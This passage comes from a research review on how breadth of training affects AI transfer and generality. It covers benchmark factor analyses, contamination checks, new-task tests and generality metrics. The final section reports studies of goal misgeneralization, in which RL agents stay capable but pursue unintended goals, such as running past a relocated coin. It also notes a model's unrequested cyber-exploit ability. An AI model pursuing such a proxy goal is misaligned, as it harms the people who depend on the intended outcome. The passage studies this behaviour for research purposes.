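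Liu and colleagues found that how much RL on one environment lowered a model's score on another depended on its earlier training. They also ran RL on a version of the model that had skipped the supervised warm-up and had only 20 steps of practice on WebShop. After RL on Sokoban, this version's WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the version whose warm-up included WebShop fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The pattern was reversed for Sokoban, which the warm-up didn't include. After RL on WebShop, the Sokoban score of the version with the warm-up fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other version's stayed at about 12.5%.

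To separate what a model learns before RL from what it learns during RL, researchers would have to vary the earlier training and then give every version the same RL. Yao and colleagues did this for the supervised stage, but they started from Qwen3-8B, which had broad pretraining. Their finding that two subjects are almost as good as eight therefore applies to a model whose pretraining probably covered all eight. A model with narrower pretraining might need RL on many more subjects, or might not learn the missing skills from RL at all.

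## What deployed frontier models do on tasks they were not trained for

Outside researchers can't vary how companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their frontier models, and they can't see most of the training. They therefore have to infer transfer from patterns in test scores, or write tests that the training is unlikely to have covered.

### One number behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. To measure how strong this tendency is, researchers use *principal component analysis*. They start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each of *K* benchmarks, and rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then they combine the columns into one weighted sum,

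*G* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₖ*z*ₖ,

where *z*ⱼ is a model's rescaled score on benchmark *j* and the squared weights add up to 1. The *first principal component* is the sum whose weights make *G* vary as much as possible from model to model. Dividing its variance by *K*, the total variance of all the columns, gives the share it explains. If every pair of benchmarks had the same positive correlation *r*, that share would be

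*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*.

For 12 unrelated benchmarks it would be about 8%, and for 12 perfectly correlated ones 100%.

Louis Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance to a single factor, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) almost 70%. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses more benchmarks, the figure is about half.

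The share may also change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

A dominant component does not explain all the variation in models' benchmark scores. Zhu held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a model's average on the other tests explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' small advantage appeared with linear prediction methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

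These analyses also cannot show a weakness that all models share, because they rescale every benchmark to an average of zero. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares six models from Google and OpenAI without removing shared strengths and weaknesses. All six were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and abilities differed much more than models did. A high correlation between tests means that models rank similarly on them, but all the models may still be poor at the same things.

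### Transfer, or training on everything?

Suppose a developer adds new problems in law and chemistry to the training of every model it releases, and training on one subject doesn't help with the other. Scores in both subjects would still rise with each release, so they would be strongly correlated across releases even with no transfer between them.

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

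Release dates are consistent with either explanation. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range included no change. This adjustment can't isolate transfer, because newer models have more data, better methods and more specialized training all at once.

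The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is slightly more informative. It separates Anthropic's Claude models from several OpenAI models. The Claude models did well on agentic tasks but less well on vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would predict. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, so Epoch AI treats the pattern as some evidence for the contingent world. A better test would use an unusual task that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know which tasks those are.

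### Answers in the training data

*Contamination* occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then raise its score by repeating answers it has seen, which makes transfer to new tasks look stronger than it is.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes checks for memorization on three sets of tests. On SWE-bench, a family of programming benchmarks, another Claude model compared each solution with the official one and estimated the probability that it had been memorized. Anthropic then removed the problems whose solutions looked memorized and scored the models again. At its reference setting, which removed 8–15% of the problems, Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points.

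Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, in its training data. It changed 100 questions or images so that the right answers changed, for example by asking about the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. Memorized answers therefore probably contributed little to the original scores, though the higher scores suggest the new versions were a bit easier.

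Anthropic found many images from a third test, MMMU-Pro, in the training data. It couldn't readily write equivalent versions of the test, so it left out the result. All these checks needed access to the training data or to a model that few outsiders could use, so other researchers usually have to write new questions instead.

### Unpublished physics calculations

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers had not been published. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each agent could write and run programs, and the researchers tested it once with web search and once without:

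| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Several of Astra's answers were right but looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions. Mistakes in reference answers make a model look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the effect of contamination.

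Most of the agents did about as well without web search, even on problems that depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. No human physicist has this coverage, but it doesn't make the calculations trivial. One problem requires adapting a published calculation from five-dimensional to four-dimensional spacetime. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra adapted the method correctly.

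The contributors often made a problem by changing their own recent work, and Chandra and colleagues describe the results as "turn-the-crank" research. On the scale of novelty, these problems are new instances or new tasks in a familiar domain. Contamination is still possible because some contributors had used AI tools to help find the answers.

Solving an open problem rules out a memorized answer more firmly, because the solution can't have been in the training data. Chandra and colleagues point out that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The techniques the agents used may still have come from the training data.

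In the physicists' experience, agents are worse at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a related, easier problem when the original is too hard. The physicists didn't measure either skill, and a benchmark of finished questions can't measure them.

### Games without instructions

Physics problems come with a stated goal, but in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games, the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing. The organization ARC Prize designed the games to require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and people can solve all of them.

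ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on games that ARC Prize keeps off its public site. GPT-6 Astra did far better, but its score depended heavily on its harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and a score of 99.9% when OpenAI's own system preserved its earlier reasoning between moves.

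In that second set-up, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it didn't succeed merely by trying more moves than a person would. It wrote compact notes about the rules and the positions of objects, and used them to plan.

This is strong evidence that a deployed model can handle new environments, but it doesn't show how much Astra's breadth of training contributed. Although the hidden games may be new to the model, the format is public, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. The comparison between harnesses also shows that a test can underestimate transfer. In the notes-only set-up at low reasoning effort, the same model scored 17.5%, which someone might have taken as the limit of its ability to generalize.

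The public games are a weaker test because anyone can build software around them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on these games in July 2026 by having a model build and check a simulation of each one. ARC Prize doesn't regard success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of general intelligence, since every game has fixed rules and a definite goal.

### When a familiar method stops working

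An agent has good reason to explore a strange game, but in a familiar setting it may not notice that something has changed. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using agents that work in a terminal.

The researchers began with tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, and used the same model to identify what each solution assumed about the computer. They then broke one assumption, for example by making a folder read-only, without changing the instructions or the grading. They kept an altered task only if the original solution failed and GPT-5.5 could still find another. On the main set of 140 pairs, the success rates were:

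| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

GPT-5.4-mini was slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but much worse on the altered ones, so success in familiar conditions didn't reliably predict adaptation. The task selection probably favours GPT-5.5, since its successes determined which tasks were kept. The researchers didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which may adapt better.

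When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, the models recovered between 59% and 82% of the lost performance, so much of the difficulty was in working out what had changed. Models that recognized the change did not always adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%.

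The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by RL. Unlike the comparisons of deployed models, this experiment controlled what the model practised. Each training set contained 8,000 tasks, counting an original task and its altered version as two:

| RL training | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 original tasks and altered versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
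| 4,000 original tasks and altered versions of the same 4,000 | 59.8% | 29.5% |

Training on more ordinary tasks did little to help the model adapt. Replacing half of them with altered versions helped much more, and the model did best with only 4,000 distinct goals. The kind of variety mattered more than the number of goals. However, the same procedure generated the changes for both training and testing, which made the test easier. On the altered tasks of a harder benchmark, training on original tasks alone gave a success rate of 2.7%, and the best of these training sets raised it only to 5.0%.

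### Twelve hours of practice

Most tests of frontier models end after a short attempt, so they can miss what an agent would learn by working longer in a new environment. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in areas such as scientific research, software, mathematics and games. An agent can run its own experiments and submit work to a hidden grader, which returns feedback. The agent learns from its accumulated experience, without further training of the underlying network.

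Averaged over all the tasks, the scores of five agents closely followed the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)ᵝ).

Here *t* is the time spent, *S*ₘₐₓ is the estimated ceiling, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time needed to reach half of it, and *β* controls how steep the curve is. If *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 were two hours and *β* were 1, an agent would reach 86% of its ceiling after 12 hours but only 8% after ten minutes, so a ten-minute test would miss most of what it could do.

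Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average scores for the rest of the 12 hours well. The same shape also fitted smaller experiments lasting 28 and 72 hours. Scores on individual tasks were much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, so the curve can't predict when an agent will solve a particular problem.

Part of the improvement comes from the measure itself, because *S*(*t*) is the best score so far, which can't fall and can rise even if an agent is guessing. Agents did better with one continuous run than with independent restarts, which is better evidence of learning. The team also estimates that the speed of this learning doubled about every three months among models released since September 2025. Newer models may be better at learning from feedback or may start with more relevant knowledge, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

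### Where Mythos Preview's cybersecurity ability came from

Claude Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to do this, and they attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, training for other purposes produced a dangerous ability.

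Outside assessments support the claim that the ability was real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model was a step up from earlier frontier models in a field already advancing quickly. Epoch AI notes the objection that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Neither point establishes where the ability came from.

Anthropic is best placed to know what it trained for, but it doesn't report a controlled experiment comparing Mythos Preview with an otherwise identical model that had less training in code. Even without explicit training, the model's data could still have included a great deal of relevant material. Anthropic's system card describes the data only in general terms, as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

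Some of the flaws were previously unknown, so Mythos Preview can't have memorized them, but it could have learned the methods for finding them from its training data. Security work also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, since fixing a flaw requires understanding it. The case is therefore better evidence of transfer between neighbouring skills than to a distant domain.

Undisclosed training can bias conclusions about transfer in either direction. If a developer trained a model on similar tasks without saying so, outsiders will mistake the effect of that training for transfer. They will also miss real transfer if they assume that developers trained for every impressive skill. The first mistake is probably more common on benchmarks, because developers have strong reasons to train models on the skills that well-known benchmarks measure.

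### Which results people see

Selective reporting can also make a model's skill look broader or narrower than it is. Developers can choose which scores to publish when they release a model, and a reader who sees only the successes will overestimate how widely the model's skill extends. Epoch AI cites the announcement of Google's Gemini 3, which included a table of 19 benchmarks on which the model led.

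Researchers who build tests often have the opposite incentive. Epoch AI suspects that tests get more attention when the best models do badly on them. The *EdgeBench* team looked for tasks on which no current agent could get the maximum score, and Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke a working solution. These choices make sense for studying learning and adaptation, but the scores don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

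Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for the hardest problems they could devise, but didn't reject problems for being solvable by an AI agent. Astra's 98% is therefore a fairer estimate of its success on well-defined physics calculations than a score on problems chosen because it had failed them would be.

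## Whether counting tasks measures generality

A count of tasks is the simplest way to describe how general a system is. The developer already has the number, publishing it reveals little about the training data, and readers can compare it with another system's. Some scales of generality also depend on counting. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which rates agents by the breadth of tasks they have mastered. Agents at the fourth level can work in the majority of human cognitive task domains, and those at the fifth can do every human cognitive task.

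### Why testing on more tasks helps

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give a mathematical argument for using many tasks. They want evaluators to stop asking whether a model is intelligent and to measure its generality instead, which they define as

*generality of M* = *average of f*(*M*, *t*) *over tasks t drawn from Q*.

Here *f* is the model's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and *Q* is the probability distribution over tasks. Nobody can test a model on every task, so evaluators average its scores on a sample of *n* tasks. Dhar and colleagues argue that this makes the error about √*n* times smaller than it would be with one task.

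For a fixed model, they are right. Suppose the model's true score varies from task to task with standard deviation *σ*₁, its results on examples of the same task vary with standard deviation *σ*₂, and each task has *m* examples. The standard error of the average is then

√(*σ*₁²/*n* + *σ*₂²/(*nm*)).

More examples per task reduce only the second term. If *σ*₁ is 0.3 and *σ*₂ is 0.5, a test with 100 examples of each of 100 tasks has an error of about 0.03. A test with 10,000 examples of one task has an error of 0.30, though it is just as long. (The paper's final formula has the error shrinking as 1/√(*nm*), which would make these two tests equally precise. That doesn't follow from the bound derived just before it, which has separate terms for *n* and *m*.)

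The argument assumes that evaluators draw tasks independently from *Q*. They usually pick tasks for which someone has already built a simulator, a dataset or an automatic grader. If 1,000 tasks come from ten generators, and a model does equally well on everything from the same generator, the test is only as precise as one with ten tasks. If the ten generators are also unrepresentative, adding tasks can make the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias. Dhar and colleagues accept that the sample has to be diverse and representative, but there is no list of all possible tasks to sample from.

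Testing on more tasks also doesn't make a model more general. If a model fails all 1,000 tasks in a good test, its generality is low and the test has measured that precisely. The number of training tasks is a different quantity, and counting them is mathematically justified only under the same assumption about where the tasks come from.

### Where one task ends and the next begins

Tasks have no natural unit. Gato's 604 tasks include each Procgen game as a single task. If Reed and colleagues had counted 1,000 levels of each of the 16 games separately, the total would have been over 16,000. Both counts are reasonable, because two levels can have different starting positions but the same goal and rules.

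A count of tasks depends on what counts as one task. *WebAnything* (2026) describes a collection of 6,172 completed website tasks, 5,856 training recordings, 5,167 distinct task IDs in the training data and 60,517 individual steps, all from 74 websites. A developer could truthfully quote any of these numbers. Making tasks by combining parts inflates the count even faster. AdA's larger pool paired worlds with 500,000 games, so one more world would have added half a million tasks.

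Counting environments instead of tasks is a somewhat better way to measure generality. *AgentMercury* (2026) generated 43,300 business tasks in 4,326 environments but used only 3,200 of the tasks (7.4%) for RL. Those tasks covered 53.5% of the environments, about what one would expect from a random draw with ten tasks per environment. The number of tasks can therefore be a poor guide to how many environments an agent has seen. But environments can be near-copies too. Every environment in this collection gives the agent 10, 14, 18, 22 or 26 tools, because the generator adds varying numbers of resources to a common core.

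Near-duplicates are also cheap to make. *Terminal-World* (2026) generated 6,884 tasks for about 1.5 cents each, excluding the cost of building their environments. To test variety, the project generated three sets of 250 tasks and grouped those with similar scenarios. The most varied set formed only 153 groups. A developer can therefore raise its task count for very little money, whether or not a system can learn anything new from the added tasks.

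### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Even a perfect count of distinct tasks would measure what a system has already learned. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In outline, the measure is

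*average over tasks of* (*skill reached* × *generalization difficulty*) / (*priors* + *experience*),

where generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met, priors are the relevant knowledge that its makers built in, and experience is the relevant training it has had. If one agent needed 1,000 hours of practice to learn each of 600 games and another needed ten, their task counts would be the same, but the second agent would be much better at acquiring skills.

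Training on many tasks might also make a system better at learning new ones, but anyone who uses the number of training tasks to measure generality is assuming that it does.

Chollet's measure is hard to apply to current models. Nobody knows how much of a language model's pretraining is relevant to a particular puzzle, so the denominator is unknown. Researchers therefore use benchmarks such as Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which need little specialized knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

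Measuring efficiency can reveal differences between systems that their scores don't show. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. However, it compares the cost of running the systems, which is different from how much experience they needed to learn.

### An effective number of tasks

One remedy for near-duplicates is to discount tasks for being similar. Ecologists do something like this when they calculate the effective number of species in a forest, which is low if nearly all the trees are oaks. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapt the idea to machine learning. Let *K* be a table of the similarity between every pair of *n* tasks, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and let *λ*₁, …, *λ*ₙ be the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*. These are never negative and add up to 1,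 so one can treat them as the shares of different kinds of task. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

*effective number* = exp(−Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ)

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, of which 97 are identical and the other three are unrelated to them and to each other. The non-zero eigenvalues are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.030 + 3 × 0.046 = 0.168, so the effective number is exp(0.168), or about 1.18. A collection of ten unrelated tasks has ten eigenvalues of 0.1, so its effective number is 10. By this measure, the smaller collection is more than eight times as diverse.

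The figure of 1.18 may seem too harsh, since the larger collection contains four different kinds of task. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalizes the score with a setting called the order, which determines how much weight common kinds get:

| Order | 97 identical tasks and 3 unrelated ones | 10 unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (number of non-zero eigenvalues) | 4 | 10 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 1.18 | 10 |
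| 2 | 1.06 | 10 |
| ∞ (1 divided by the largest eigenvalue) | 1.03 | 10 |

Order 0 counts the kinds of task present, and the higher orders also reflect how evenly the collection is divided among them. A developer could raise the order-1 score from 1.18 to 4 by deleting 96 of the identical tasks, which would add nothing new to learn. As with the thousand colour tasks in the eigenvalue example, the duplicates reduce the rarer tasks' share of the collection but don't remove them. A low effective number therefore suggests that the collection is unbalanced, but it doesn't prove that the collection covers tasks poorly.

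Friedman and Dieng also recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality. A hundred broken environments with nothing in common would get a perfect score.

### Similar in what way?

The effective number depends heavily on how the developer measures similarity. If ten tasks are unrelated, the effective number is 10. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, it is about 5.3, and at 0.9 it is only 1.6. For Gato's control tasks, treating tasks in the same domain as identical and tasks in different domains as unrelated gives an effective number between five and six. Treating every task as unrelated gives 596. The true figure is surely between these extremes, but the formula can't narrow the range.

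The same difficulty arises with real measurements. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) estimates the effective number of designs among 73 websites. Sorting the sites into types gave 6 or 8, depending on the formula. Comparing images of whole pages gave 12, and comparing only a small part of each page gave 16.

Training tasks are easiest to compare by the text of their descriptions, but Zhu and colleagues point out that this text may not reflect the abilities a model learns from the tasks. Varied descriptions didn't help in their own selection experiment. The three sets of terminal tasks show how comparing text can mislead. The set with the most scenario groups combined 25 skills with ten fictional users each, while the other two sets used 50 skills, so its greater variety came from new stories around fewer skills. In the collection of business tasks, comparing the tools available to the agent separated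 the domains clearly, while comparing the wording of the tasks did not.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of diversity, including the Vendi score. All of them work on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. They separated three aspects of diversity: how many categories a dataset has (variety), how evenly its items are spread among them (balance) and how much the categories differ (disparity). They then built series of five datasets in which only one aspect changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets in the right order.

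No measure responded to one aspect alone, so a higher score can't show which aspect increased. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score's average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.77, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88. The average distance between pairs, the most commonly used measure, did worse than either. Disparity was the hardest aspect to detect, though how different the kinds of task are matters a great deal for transfer. Some measures also did much better or worse with a different embedding network. Su and colleagues tested only the ordering, so even with a reliable measure, a dataset that scores twice as high as another might not be twice as diverse.

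A transfer matrix would be the most relevant measure of similarity for predicting transfer, but building one for 604 tasks would require 604 separate training runs. The results would apply only to the model used in those runs, and they wouldn't fit the formula directly, because transfer can be negative and can be stronger in one direction than the other. Having these results would also make the effective number much less necessary.

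### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid choosing a sample by including every environment that a computer could simulate. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and measure it by

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ *over environments μ of* 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*).

*V* is agent *π*'s expected total reward in environment *μ*, scaled to be at most 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones.

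Under this weighting, it hardly matters whether one counts a game or its levels. Suppose the shortest program for the game is *g* bits long. Specifying one of 1,000 levels takes about 10 more bits, so each level has a weight of roughly 2^(−*g*−10). Together the 1,000 levels weigh about 2^(−*g*), the same as a single game.

The measure has serious problems in practice. No program can calculate *K* for every environment, and *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing *K* with a complexity measure that also accounts for running time. The weights fall so quickly as complexity increases that complicated environments hardly affect the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to simulate, yet those that need 100 or fewer determine almost the entire score. An online shop or a kitchen needs far more than 100.

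The length of a program also depends on the programming language. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that one can choose a language in which a single environment almost completely determines the score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a suitable choice of language can bring the score of any agent that a computer can run arbitrarily close to the maximum. One of their constructions gives a large weight to an environment that stops giving rewards once the agent departs from a chosen policy. An agent that follows this policy then scores highly, however simple the policy is. The formula therefore needs an agreed language, much as the Vendi score needs an agreed similarity measure.

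### Solving everything up to a level of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate how general an agent is from how capable it is. For them, a fully general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. Let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Then

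*capability* Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) *dh*,

*spread* *S* = √(2 ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) *dh* − Ψ²),

*generality* = 1/*S*.

The integral in the spread is larger when more of the agent's successes are on hard tasks. For a given capability, it is smallest when the agent solves all the easy tasks and nothing else. Take three invented agents and tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10:

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
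|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5 and none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| No task below difficulty 5 and every task above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three agents solve the same number of tasks, so the count doesn't distinguish them. The agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty might be a specialist that can do all the number puzzles and none of the word puzzles. The measure shows this gap even if nobody has sorted the puzzles by subject. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a similar case when they compared 48 people with 12 computer programs at continuing series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series but failed simple ones that followed other patterns.

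(Dhar and colleagues also adopt this measure, but they give a different formula for spread. Under their version, an agent that solves everything up to a certain difficulty would become less general as that difficulty rose.)

The approach needs a measure of difficulty, and the choice of measure can change which system ranks as most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers. A kind of decision tree was the most general when they rated a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. When they instead measured difficulty by the number of conditions needed to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine, a different type of classifier. The problem is worse across domains because there is no agreed way to compare the difficulty of a chess problem with that of a translation.

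The result also applies only to the tasks in the test. A program that solves every easy maze is fully general among mazes, even if it can do nothing else. The measure does not remove duplicates either, so a hundred copies of a task still affect the average at their level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had to decide whether to treat 49 video games with five variants each as 245 separate items or merge the variants.

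### Profiles of abilities

Another approach replaces the single number with a profile. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes ADeLe, a set of tests in which every question is rated on 18 kinds of demand, covering reasoning skills and knowledge, on a scale that starts at 0 and can go above 5. Researchers can use the ratings to see what a benchmark requires, and compare them with a model's past results to predict whether the model will answer a given question correctly. Adding a thousand mazes with the same ratings would raise the task count without widening the range of demands.

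*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes profiles of ten mental faculties, such as reasoning and attention, and compares each system with a sample of people. A profile can show that a system is strong in nine faculties and weak in one, which an average would hide.

These methods need a list of abilities chosen in advance, and people or models to rate the tasks. A test meant to measure attention may measure something else, and a model can give very different answers to the same question on different runs. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* treats level 4 as high in both working memory and understanding other people, but doesn't assume that the two are equally demanding. Adding up levels across abilities to get one figure for generality would therefore make little sense.

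A matching profile also doesn't guarantee transfer, because an agent may depend on a feature of the interface. The agent trained on BabyAI, for example, depended on the list of available actions.

### Performance on held-out tasks

The most direct approach is to test a system on held-out tasks and report the results separately for each degree of novelty. This doesn't require a theory of task similarity or a list of abilities. For example, the results could show that an agent solves 95% of new levels, 60% of new tasks and only 10% of tasks in new environments. Neither an average score nor a count of tasks would show this limit.

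The approach needs a fair baseline and knowledge of the training data, and outsiders rarely have that knowledge for frontier models. The number of tasks in the test can also mislead. If 1,000 held-out tasks come from three new domains, they provide only three independent observations of what happens when the domain changes. The score could be very precise for those three domains and still be a poor guide to performance in a fourth.

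### What a report of breadth should state

A task count is still useful if readers can see what it includes. A developer who reports on the breadth of a system's training should state:

- how many environments, tasks, instances and recorded attempts there were, what rule separated one from another, and how many generators produced them;
- what share of the training each group of tasks received, since a task can be in the collection and hardly ever come up;
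- how similar the tasks are, with the similarity measure and the order used for any effective number, and preferably the result with a second similarity measure;
- what earlier training, such as pretraining on text, had already covered;
- the scores on held-out tasks at each step of novelty, the baseline for each score, and the number of separate environments and domains behind it.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines environment diversity as broad, non-redundant coverage of tasks, states, tools and wording. Reporting these four separately would make it harder to present reworded tasks as new ones.

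If there is room for only one result, the score in new environments, with its baseline, is a better choice than the task count, because a developer can double the count without changing what the system can do.

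## How breadth affects the goals an agent pursues on new tasks

An agent may score low on a new task because it can't do the task, or because it can but does something else. Broad training could therefore improve an agent's ability on new tasks without giving it the right goal. This second kind of failure can do more harm. A household robot that easily finds its way around an unfamiliar kitchen and then throws out the food does more damage than one that can't find its way around.

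*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as behaviour in which the agent could achieve the intended goal but acts consistently with a different goal that also worked in training. This definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or want anything. The problem can occur even when the reward is entirely correct, so it is different from rewarding the wrong thing.

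### A coin that never moves

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether CoinRun agents learn to seek the coin or only to run right. They trained agents on 100,000 levels, far more than agents usually need to handle new levels in Procgen, the benchmark that includes CoinRun. They then moved the coin from its usual place at the far right. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far.

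Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Random placement in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The agents still had plenty of examples to learn from, since 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 100 million training levels, a thousand times more than before. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level still ran past it when it was moved. The agent scored about the same when the coin was invisible, so it was hitting the coin only by accident. An agent trained with a modest change, where the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, learned to find it anywhere.

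A little variety in training isn't always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

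Sometimes the training tasks don't determine the intended goal. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A person who had seen only yellow lines also couldn't have known whether colour or shape mattered.

### Longer episodes in a world with monsters

Variety can also be missing within a task. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster attacks. A shield protects the agent from one attack and destroys the monster. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

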